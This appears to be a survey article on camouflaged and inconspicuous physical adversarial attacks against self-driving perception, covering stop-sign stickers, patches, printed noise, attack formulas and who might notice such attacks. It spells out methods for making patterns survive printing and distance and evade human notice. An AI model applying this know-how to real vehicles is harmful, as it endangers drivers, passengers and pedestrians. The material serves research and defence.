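# Inconspicuous and Camouflage-Style Adversarial Attacks on Driving Systems

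## How cars see the road and how their vision can be fooled

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input, made to cause a wrong output. Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance use neural networks to interpret camera images. Since about 2017, researchers have shown that stickers, posters and painted patterns can make these networks misread a sign or miss a vehicle. Many of these changes are easy to see, and someone may remove them before they do any harm, so some researchers have designed attacks that look like graffiti, decoration or ordinary street clutter. The danger these inconspicuous designs pose is disputed, and it depends partly on how a car uses camera images to control its movement.

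### From camera frame to brake pedal

The traditional design splits driving into programs that run one after another. When a car approaches a stop sign, its camera captures many frames a second, each a grid of pixel values. A neural network called an object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a frame and gives it a label, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. A tracker then matches the boxes across successive frames and keeps a running list of objects, so the sign stays on the list even if the detector misses it in one frame. A prediction module estimates where other road users will go in the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and a speed, in this case a stop at the line, and the controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The car's movement changes what the camera sees, and the cycle repeats with the next frame.

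Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, built a chain of this kind to study attacks on stop signs. They separate an error in one component, such as a detector that misses the sign in some frames, from a system-level effect, such as a car that runs past the stop line. In their model, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake, so a detector that misses the sign at 40 metres but detects it at 20 has made an error with no system-level effect. By contrast, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, stress that later stages amplify the mistakes of earlier ones. A tracker can bridge a few missed frames, but if the detector keeps missing the sign, the planner receives no information about it.

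Newer designs separate these stages less clearly. In its narrowest sense, "end-to-end" meant a network that turned a camera image straight into a steering command, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Many current systems called end-to-end still compute a bird's-eye map of the scene or a list of objects along the way, but their engineers train the parts together to improve the final driving plan. Hu and colleagues describe vision-language-action models as a network that processes images and language, joined to a component that outputs actions. These models take in camera images, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and output a series of waypoints or control values. Some drive the car on their own, while others reason slowly and pass guidance to a faster planner, which can enforce physical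 and safety limits.

In an end-to-end car, an altered sign could change the planned path without any module visibly mislabelling anything, and Guan and colleagues note that failures in such systems can be harder to debug. Most of the evidence comes from attacks on individual perception tasks. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 physical attacks on tasks such as classification, detection and depth estimation, so these results apply most directly to the traditional chain.

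The consequences of an error also depend on who is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. SAE's chart divides the levels by whether a human has to supervise, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported. At Levels 0 to 2 a human must supervise, even when the car steers and brakes by itself. At Levels 3 to 5 the system performs the complete driving task, although at Level 3 a person must still be ready to drive when the system asks. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) gives Waymo's cars as an example of Level 4. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) reports that carmakers are concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance.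 In those cars a supervising driver may spot the system's mistake and resume control, which researchers call a takeover.

### Attacks as optimisation problems

A neural network is trained using a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network's output for the image $x$ is far from the correct answer $y$. Training adjusts the network's internal weights $\theta$ to make the loss small. To find an attack, researchers keep $\theta$ fixed and adjust the image to make the loss large.

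In a noise attack the adjustment must stay small at every pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem in a form equivalent to

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the bound. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had found a fast approximate solution. They compute for every pixel whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss, and then move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, they changed the label that the GoogLeNet classifier gave to a photograph.

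They use simple arithmetic to explain why such a small change is enough. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by up to $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a tiny change to each one can add up to a large shift.

A patch attack gives up smallness and confines the change to one area instead:

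$$\max_{p}\; L\big(\theta,\; (1-M)\odot x + M\odot p,\; y\big)$$

The mask $M$ equals one inside the patch and zero elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $p$ may take any valid pixel values. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used this freedom to make a sticker that works in many scenes. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They think the sticker works because a classifier must assign one label to the whole picture, and the sticker is more salient to the network than any real object.

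Neither formula allows for a moving camera. A pattern that fools a network from one position often fails after a small change of angle or lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this through expectation over transformation, which averages the attacker's objective over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x')) \;-\; \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big]$$

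Here $x'$ is the altered object, $y^{*}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and each $t$ is a possible combination of camera distance, angle and lighting. The second term penalises visible differences from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed this way. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, and a turtle in two.

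Athalye and colleagues found that robustness over a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, and they give no guarantee for views outside that range. A car approaching a sign passes through a wide range of distances and angles, which pushes attackers toward changes that people can see. According to *AdvScene* (2026), the method is still commonly used for physical patches, but a patch cannot adapt once it is in place. Its effect then depends on the angles and distances from which passing cars view it.

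### How researchers score an attack

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The attacker knows the model's structure and weights | A team attacks a sign classifier that it trained itself |
| Black-box | The attacker has no access to the inside of the model | An attacker submits photographs and sees only the labels that come back |
| Transfer | An attack designed on one model succeeds against another | Brown and colleagues computed a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth |
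| Attack success rate | The share of trials in which the model makes the error the attacker wanted | A classifier reads 12 of 15 photographs of a stop sign as a speed limit: 80% |
| AP50 | A detector's score from 0 to 100, which an attack that hides objects lowers | A detector scores 90 on plain cars and 40 on patterned ones: a drop of 50 points |

The "50" in AP50 means that a detection counts as correct only if its box and the true box share at least half of the total area they cover. The score combines the fraction of detections that are correct with the fraction of real objects that the detector finds.

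Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) divide the number of successes by the number of all adversarial examples, while some experimenters divide by only the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The rate also depends on whether the attack is targeted. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the same sticker can have two quite different success rates.

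### Imperceptible, inconspicuous, natural

An imperceptible change is one that people cannot see even when looking for it, like the noise that Goodfellow and colleagues added. An inconspicuous change is visible but unlikely to draw attention or suspicion. Naturalness is how ordinary an image or object looks to people, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. A natural-looking image can still be conspicuous, as a sharp photograph of a dog would be on a stop sign.

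Papers use words like "inconspicuous" and "stealthy" loosely. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) tries to make a patch inconspicuous by making it realistic enough that people take it for a real scrawl. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) uses "inconspicuous" for a dotted sticker placed on the camera rather than the road sign. Wang and colleagues describe patches on a stop sign as "very stealthy", although anyone in front of the sign could see them.

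In much of the work on vehicles, "camouflage" means a pattern that covers the whole surface so that a camera sees it from any side, and the pattern may be very conspicuous. In other papers it means blending in. Brown and colleagues, for example, added a constraint that keeps a patch close to a chosen picture. A version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of its effectiveness against the classifiers. The researchers also doubted that attackers would always disguise their patches, since many systems run without a person checking each input, and a passer-by might take the patch for art.

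### The stop-sign stickers

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made the best-known attempt to disguise an attack on a road sign. They wanted a change that was "visible, but inconspicuous", so they confined it to a mask shaped like graffiti or abstract art. To optimise the change, they averaged over simulated variations and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, and they penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

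The researchers built two sign classifiers to attack. The first recognised 17 common American signs and was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. In stationary tests from 15 combinations of distance and angle, abstract black and white stickers made it classify a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" every time. Stickers that imitated graffiti lettering succeeded in 67% of the tests, and all five failures came at ten feet or less. The team also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour on a straight track. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames, and a similar design succeeded in 87.5% against the second classifier, which was trained mostly on German signs.

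These numbers are high for physical objects outdoors, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The team had full access to both classifiers and cropped each image by hand to fill it with the sign. With looser, partly random crops, the rate at which the classifier gave the label the attacker chose averaged 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second. The rates for any wrong label were 90% and 100%.

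A car's detector must first find the sign in the whole frame, because no one crops the image for it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a critique that used data shared by Eykholt's group, disputed that the stickers could fool such detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had set out to attack only classifiers, and cited newer work in which an improved version of their method fooled YOLO, a widely used detector. The two positions are compatible, since the critique concerned the original stickers and the YOLO result came from a later design.

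Eykholt and colleagues argued that most people expect graffiti on street signs and ignore it, which would hide the attack "in the human psyche". They did not test this claim, and every success rate they reported measures how often the attack fooled a classifier.

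## Who would have to notice an attack, and when

The argument for disguising an attack is that people can stop one they notice. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, call stealthiness "a critical factor" in real settings because people there often take part in perception and decisions. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) adds that an obviously artificial pattern is easy to detect and remove. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) points out that an attacker has to put up a patch in advance, and that keeping it undetected for long is difficult. All three papers assume an observer who looks at the right moment, recognises a problem and can act on it.

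### The possible observers

In a car at Level 2 or below, the supervising driver has only seconds to look but can correct the error immediately by braking or steering. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of road-surface patches that mislead lane-centring systems, uses 2.5 seconds as the average driver reaction time. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 34 metres in that time. If it then needs 15 metres to brake, as in the stop-sign model of Wang and colleagues, the driver must notice the problem roughly 50 metres before the stop line.

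A driver does not need to know what an adversarial attack is to notice that the car is not slowing down for a stop sign. But a car that has missed the sign behaves normally until it should have started braking, and by then there may be too little time to intervene. An odd-looking sign could alert the driver earlier. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) likewise treats disguise as important because supervising drivers should intervene when they see a problem.

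Robotaxi passengers have no duty to watch the road, and some fall asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who remembered soft music on the way home and then firefighters opening the door. An awake passenger would have to connect a missed stop with the sign's appearance. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) expect passengers to make this connection and become suspicious when cars fail to stop at an altered sign. By then the car has made the error, so the passenger's report can protect only later cars.

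Robotaxi companies also employ agents who help the cars remotely. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as a small army of overseers. Waymo (2026) said about 70 were on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles a week. That is about 340 miles of driving per agent every hour, so they cannot watch every junction. The car's software can request help in unusual situations, and an agent can then view the camera feeds. But if an attack makes the software highly confident in a wrong interpretation, it may never send a request.

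Even an agent who spotted the problem would have limited power. Waymo's agents advise the car but do not steer it, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and only a response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle. It is hard to estimate how many errors remote staff catch across the industry. US senator Ed Markey's office reported that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their remote operators intervene.

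Pedestrians and other drivers usually see a sign for a few seconds. They can't see what label a passing car gives it, and if they can still read "STOP", they have little reason to think further. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) notes that stickers on road signs are fairly common, don't stop people from understanding the signs, and aren't immediately removed. A worried passer-by could still report the sticker or pull it off.

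Road crews and police can look for longer and have the authority to clean or replace a sign. They also don't need to identify an attack to end it, because a crew can remove a sticker as ordinary vandalism. However, a daytime inspection could miss the reflective patches that Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, which are hard to notice by day and are activated by headlights at night.

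Investigators have the most time, often months, and can compare many incidents. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that federal regulators were checking whether an earlier software fix had worked, because robotaxis reportedly kept passing stopped school buses illegally. These failures happened in ordinary traffic, but investigators could respond to an attack in the same way, with a remedy for the whole fleet, once they had found the cause. They could examine a sticker that is still on the sign, but the projected patterns that Lovisotto and colleagues studied leave no trace once the attacker switches off the projector.

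### The threat as a chain of probabilities

These people can interrupt an attack at different points, which is easier to see if the threat is written as a product:

$$P = P(I)\; P(S\mid I)\; P(F\mid I,S)\; P(B\mid I,S,F)\; P(U\mid I,S,F,B)$$

$I$ is the event that the attacker installs the attack unnoticed, and $S$ is the event that it stays in place until the target car arrives. $F$ means that the attack fools the model, $B$ means that the model's error changes the vehicle's behaviour, and $U$ means that no person corrects this in time. Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. The product $P$ is the chance that one attempt leads to an uncorrected driving error. Not every such error causes a crash, since a car that runs a stop sign may find the junction empty. To estimate the risk, an assessor also needs to know how often anyone will try an attack and how much damage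 would follow. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) defines risk exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost.

Passers-by and police affect $I$ and $S$, road crews affect $S$, and a supervising driver affects $U$. Disguise should raise $I$, $S$ and $U$, but it tends to lower $F$ because the attacker has fewer shapes and colours to choose from when the pattern must look ordinary.

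Most published success rates measure only $F$, and even that can be unstable. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked deployed vision systems in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* and found that a model's predictions on video varied widely from frame to frame, so an attack nearly succeeded in some frames and failed completely in others. $F$ also doesn't predict $B$ well. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, ran stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the detector results often contradicted those for the whole vehicle.

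An example with invented numbers shows how much $S$ can matter. Suppose a conspicuous sticker fools the model 90% of the time but has a 30% chance of removal each day, while an inconspicuous one fools the model only 50% of the time but has a 2% daily chance of removal. If all the other probabilities are 1, the chance of success after seven days is $0.9 \times 0.7^7 \approx 0.07$ for the conspicuous sticker and $0.5 \times 0.98^7 \approx 0.43$ for the inconspicuous one.

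| When the target car arrives | Conspicuous sticker | Inconspicuous sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after placement | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After 1 day | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| After 2 days | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| After 7 days | 0.07 | 0.43 |

But if the attack has to work only once, right after placement, the conspicuous sticker is clearly better for the attacker. With these numbers, that advantage lasts less than two days.

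The attacker's goal matters as much as the delay. Suppose that one vulnerable car passes each day, starting on the day of placement, until someone removes the sticker. The conspicuous sticker would fool 3 cars on average ($0.9/0.3$) and the inconspicuous one 25 ($0.5/0.02$). But an attacker who wants just one error, from any car, would succeed about 97% of the time with the conspicuous sticker and 98% with the inconspicuous one, so disguise would hardly help. These percentages assume that each car responds independently. If every car ran the same software and reacted the same way, an attack that failed on the first car would fail on all of them, and the chances would fall to the single-car rates of 90% and 50%.

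A supervising driver can reverse the order again, even on the first day. Suppose that drivers correct 60% of the errors caused by the conspicuous sticker, because it has alerted them, but only 20% of those caused by the inconspicuous one. Straight after placement, the chance of an uncorrected error is then $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ for the conspicuous sticker and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ for the inconspicuous one. Only experiments with drivers can show whether correction rates differ this much.

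### The case against stressing visibility

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned whether attackers need to hide their changes at all. They found well over fifty papers on defences that allowed the attacker only a small change, as in a noise attack. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example.

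That finding counts against imperceptible noise. Inconspicuous attacks fit better into what Gilmer and colleagues call "non-suspicious input", where the attacker may present anything that looks real to a person. They considered such attacks plausible only where someone is watching. In one of their examples, banned people trying to get past face-recognition cameras need a disguise that looks like a real face, but only because security guards patrol the area. By the same reasoning, an attacker has to avoid alerting the driver of a Level 2 car, but a driverless car has no driver to alert, so disguise can help only by keeping the attack in place for longer or making it harder to trace.

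Gilmer and colleagues argued that knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car. A subtle adversarial sign takes effort and expertise and may not transfer to the model in the car. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars already have to cope with missing signs. They concede that "in some cases, subtlety will strengthen the attack", since a less noticeable change may give the attacker better deniability or last longer before anyone detects it.

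Several later authors agreed. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also says that obscuring or removing a sign is easier, and that a less distinguishable attack could stay in use for longer, although attackers do not always need this. Ivan Evtimov's agreement carries particular weight because he helped design the stop-sign stickers. After examining deployed systems with millions of users, he and his colleagues confirmed Gilmer's observation and judged unsophisticated attacks "currently more probable and just as hard to defend against". Outside driving, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) similarly reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from industry and academia, could not identify any real attacker who used the gradient calculations on which most research attacks depend.

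A missing stop sign endangers human drivers too, which gives them a reason to report it, while a sign with a few stickers still works for them. Removing a sign also affects every car that passes. Lovisotto and colleagues accept that a permanent patch is equivalent to removing or covering the sign. They used a projector partly for that reason, since an attacker can switch it on for one chosen vehicle. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer's paper, wrote that for security it matters whether a model's errors are easy to find, highly repeatable and shared between models. One sticker design copied onto many signs could cause errors with all three properties if a whole fleet ran a vulnerable model.

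Raff and colleagues argue that attackers with full knowledge of a model usually have simpler ways to do harm, but they expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest method if companies improve only their standard security and their models' accuracy. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 claim that there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples in the object detectors of autonomous vehicles, which two papers contradicted the following year by demonstrating physical attacks on camera-based detectors. The argument that sabotage is easier is convincing for a vandal who wants any car to miss one sign today, but it is weaker for someone who wants to choose the victim, repeat the attack or avoid blame.

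Another objection is that people can see a pattern without recognising it as an attack. Gilmer and colleagues observe that whether people detect a change depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to look. Most road users have little time or motivation. A survey question can itself prompt people to look. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) asked participants whether an image was likely to appear in daily life, rather than whether it looked malicious, because the latter question could bias the answers.

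Conspicuousness probably hurts an attacker most when a person or a machine carries the pattern. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition, and point out that the patch itself shows that the wearer is trying to hide. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) makes a similar point about large printed patches carried by a drone, which would immediately look suspicious. A sticker on a pole has no wearer to question, so a strange design may last longer there than on a hat.

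### Why testing only conspicuous attacks can mislead

In the worked example, an assessor who tested only the conspicuous sticker could misjudge the threat to a car that arrives a week later. The sticker has a 90% success rate against the model, but someone would probably have removed it by then, which lowers its chance of success to 7%. Reporting 90% would therefore be twelve times too high. Reporting 7% would be right for that sticker but six times too low for the inconspicuous one, which is more dangerous in this scenario despite its lower success rate in the laboratory.

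Results about people have the same limitation. Drivers who take over when they see a garish sign might not react to one that merely looks dirty. Likewise, a road crew's quick removal of a bright poster is weak evidence of how long a faded decal would last. Fang and colleagues give another reason to test ordinary-looking changes: paint, wear and decals change how vehicles look even without an attack, and detectors have to cope with them. Conspicuous attacks still belong in the tests, especially for driverless cars, where a bright sticker needs to last only until the first car arrives.

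## Model experiments on why noise fades and patches stand out

Invisible noise would best suit an attacker who wants to avoid attention, but printed noise loses much of its strength before it reaches the model. Patches survive better but usually look odd. Experiments on classifiers and detectors explain most of this difference and show how much an attack must weaken to become less noticeable.

### From the printer to the model

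If someone computes noise for a picture of a stop sign and prints the result at full size, the printer is the first thing to change the pattern. Its inks cover only part of the range of colours that a screen can show, so it replaces the rest with nearby colours. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this loss by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The colours became 46% less vivid on average, and half of them shifted by 14.4 or more on a standard scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Noise is much fainter than these shifts. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 256 levels, and noise of 8 levels changes the lightness of a mid-grey by only about 3 on the same scale.

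*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions, although this figure doesn't show how large the differences were. A colour shift may not erase noise, because noise consists of small differences between neighbouring points. If the printer darkens the whole sign evenly, most of those differences remain, but they vanish where it prints two similar colours as the same one.

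Outdoors, shade and the camera's automatic exposure make the remaining differences larger or smaller, and glare can hide them. Lens blur and the car's movement then mix light from neighbouring points on the sign. Distance has a similar effect, and simple arithmetic shows how large it is. The width of an object in the image, in pixels, is

$$w = \frac{fL}{d}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $L$ is the object's real width and $d$ is its distance. For a sign 76 cm wide, 50 metres from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, $w = 2000 \times 0.76 / 50 \approx 30$ pixels. Each pixel covers about 2.5 cm of the sign and records roughly the average colour of that small square, so finer detail blends together.

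Suppose the attacker computed the noise on a grid of 224 by 224 cells, each 3.4 mm wide on the printed sign. At 50 metres, one camera pixel averages about 54 cells. If each cell is randomly lighter or darker by $\varepsilon$, the average of $n$ cells typically differs from the original colour by only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$. Noise of 8 levels therefore shrinks to $8/\sqrt{54} \approx 1.1$ levels, close to the smallest difference the image can store.

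| Distance | Width of the sign in the image | Width covered by one pixel | What remains of 8-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 15 pixels | 5.0 cm | 0.5 levels |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 2.5 cm | 1.1 levels |
| 20 m | 76 pixels | 1.0 cm | 2.7 levels |
| 10 m | 152 pixels | 0.5 cm | 5.4 levels |

The noise grows stronger as the car approaches, but that may be too late for the attacker. The stop-sign model of Wang and colleagues uses a braking distance of 15 metres, so noise that works only within 10 metres would leave the detector plenty of time to find the sign first.

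Driving software often shrinks each frame before the detector processes it, and this resampling removes more detail. If it reduced a frame from 1,920 pixels across to 640, the sign at 50 metres would be 10 pixels wide, and each pixel would cover 7.6 cm. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) describe the same loss in patches, where rescaling and distance both mix neighbouring colours, which smooths out fine patterns and weakens the attack.

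The table assumes noise without larger structure, which is the worst case for the attacker. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that adversarial noise is not always fine-grained, since its structure depends on the dataset. An attacker can also choose coarser noise, as *Guessing Smart* (2018) does, partly because geometric changes to an image often dampen fine patterns. The drawback is that coarser noise is easier to see. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that people could see noise that varies slowly across the image at a bound of 16 levels.

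Distance blurs both the attack pattern and the real object, so whether it helps the defender depends on which fades faster. In *AdvSerial* (2026), the confidence of detectors under attack fell steadily as a person walked from 5 to 30 metres away from the camera. In a simulation by Shrestha and colleagues of decals on vehicle roofs seen from the air, the pattern faded faster than the object, and the attack's success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

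### Noise that allows for the printer

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker can correct for these losses in advance. To improve the noise, the attacker needs a gradient, which describes how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Software can compute a gradient through a neural network but not through a printer or a camera.

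The researchers worked around this with a straight-through estimate. They printed the altered image, photographed the print and ran the photograph through the model, so the loss included the real distortions. To compute the gradient, they then pretended that printing and photographing had changed nothing:

$$\nabla_\delta L\big(f(d(x+\delta)),\,y\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_z L\big(f(z),\,y\big)\Big|_{z=d(x+\delta)}$$

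Here $f$ is the model, $\delta$ is the noise and $d$ is everything the printer and camera do to the image. The estimate's direction is usually right even if its size is wrong, because a pixel that is brighter on the screen is normally brighter in the photograph too. That is enough for many noise attacks, which use only the direction. The researchers adjusted the noise, printed it again and repeated the cycle.

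The researchers tested this with printed copies of six photographs, five of which the classifier labelled correctly without noise. Noise computed over several steps without the straight-through estimate left no correct labels on screen. Printing partly undid this attack, and the classifier labelled three images correctly at each of the bounds of 2, 4 and 8 levels, and two at 16. With the estimate, the printed noise left two correct labels at a bound of 2 levels and none at 4, 8 or 16. Six images are a small sample, and the researchers fitted the noise to one printer, one phone camera and flat sheets of paper.

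For a street setting, the researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator. They added noise to a painting on a flat panel in 20 scenes and measured how well a detector found the vehicles and pedestrians.

| Change to the painting | AP50 |
|---|---|
| None | 43.29 |
| Noise of up to 2 levels | 33.20 |
| Noise of up to 4 levels | 17.12 |
| Noise of up to 8 levels | 4.22 |
| Unlimited change | 0.00 |

At 8 levels, false objects rose from 15 to 110 and missed ones from 306 to 436. The way the attacker computed the pattern mattered more than its strength. An unlimited change computed without the estimate lowered AP50 only to 38.73, a smaller drop than the faintest noise computed with the estimate caused.

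A rendered scene cannot show whether a real print would do the same. CARLA simulates lighting and materials, but the panel receives the exact colours the attacker requests, with no ink limits, fading or dirt. The paper test used real ink and a real camera but no road. Neither experiment tested a printed sign with a moving car, and Xu and colleagues left robustness to changing surroundings for future work. Their method also needs the model's weights and repeated images of the pattern as the target camera would record it, which an outsider would struggle to get.

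*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a later physical test that used an ordinary laser printer to add invisible noise to voting ballots. A ballot scanner reads paper at a fixed distance under its own light, so the test avoids the losses from changing distance and lighting that matter most on a road.

### Noise inside the camera feed

An attacker who changes the image after the camera has captured it avoids the effects of printing, weather and distance. The noise reaches the software exactly as computed, and it can be invisible, like the noise that Goodfellow and colleagues added to digital photographs. Shrestha and colleagues treat such results as a measure of what an attack can do when the imaging process does not interfere.

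Bagley and colleagues point out that this kind of attack requires access to the vehicle's electronics or software, whereas an attacker who alters the scene needs none. The chance of installing the attack unnoticed, $P(I)$, therefore depends on the car's computer security instead of on passers-by. Someone with that much access might have simpler options, such as replacing the whole frame with an old one. Invisibility would help mainly against investigators who review recorded video, since nobody on the street could see the change.

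### Why patches look strange

A patch covers only a small part of the image, so each of its pixels must change more to have the same effect as noise spread over the whole image. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, give this as the reason patches need large changes in colour and so attract attention. In the linear model described earlier, a patch covering 1% of the image needs changes 100 times larger to shift the output as far. Noise of 2 levels would become a change of 200 levels, most of the way from black to white. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide.

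*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) attributes the conspicuous look of physical attacks to the need to work despite changes in lighting, pose and distance. Fine detail disappears at a distance, which favours large shapes with strong contrast.

Shrestha and colleagues measured how much less effective a patch is when it has to work on more than one image. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, in 24 aerial images. Patches fitted separately to each image succeeded in all 24, and the model lost 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. A single patch computed from 855 training examples succeeded in 58% of the same images, and the model lost only 6.5% of those pixels. An attacker can try to compensate with a larger or bolder pattern. An attacker may also need such a pattern to fool several unfamiliar models, because a subtle one may exploit a weakness that only one model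 has.

The basic patch formula contains only the model's loss, so it does not penalise an odd appearance. A faded poster and a burst of neon blotches score equally well if they cause equal errors. Few pixel patterns resemble anything familiar, and the optimisation is unlikely to produce one by chance. Researchers often add penalties for abrupt colour changes and unprintable colours, but these mainly help the pattern stay effective when printed.

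Some limits can even strengthen a patch. Bagley and colleagues restricted theirs to solid blocks of colour while they optimised it. On a standard set of photographs of people, it lowered the detector YOLOv2's average precision, a score like AP50, to 16.28, compared with 24.97 for an ordinary patch. When they turned a finished patch into blocks, the score was 30.64, so the optimisation had to include the limit from the start.

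They then showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The block patches usually did better than the ordinary one, but the results were erratic, and attacks on unfamiliar models were too weak to report. When Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, none of the 21 attacks within the simulated height range succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the result is consistent with the 12.1% they found in simulation.

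### Visible and inconspicuous signs compared

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) compared inconspicuous and visible attacks in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*. They computed an inconspicuous attack on a stop sign, limiting the changes to compact, greyish marks that would look like graffiti or dirt. They relaxed those limits for a visible attack. They printed the altered signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them to imitate an approaching car.

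They tested three network designs, each trained once on American and once on German signs. One design contains a spatial transformer, a component that can shift, rotate or zoom the image before the network classifies it. The table shows how often each classifier produced the attacker's chosen label.

| Network | Training signs | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | American | 100.0% | 100.0% |
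| Large | American | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| Spatial transformer | American | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small | German | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Large | German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Spatial transformer | German | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The visible attack did better than the inconspicuous one against four classifiers and equally well against the other two. Its average success rate was 51%, compared with 26%. Much of that gap comes from the last row, without which the averages are 41% and 31%. The researchers also optimised the two attacks for different numbers of rounds, so visibility may not explain the whole difference.

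Both attacks fooled the small network trained on American signs every time. It has the same design as the network Eykholt and colleagues attacked with their stickers. In digital tests, five general-purpose networks were mostly harder to fool than the three traditional designs. Results on the best-known target may therefore overstate the danger to other classifiers.

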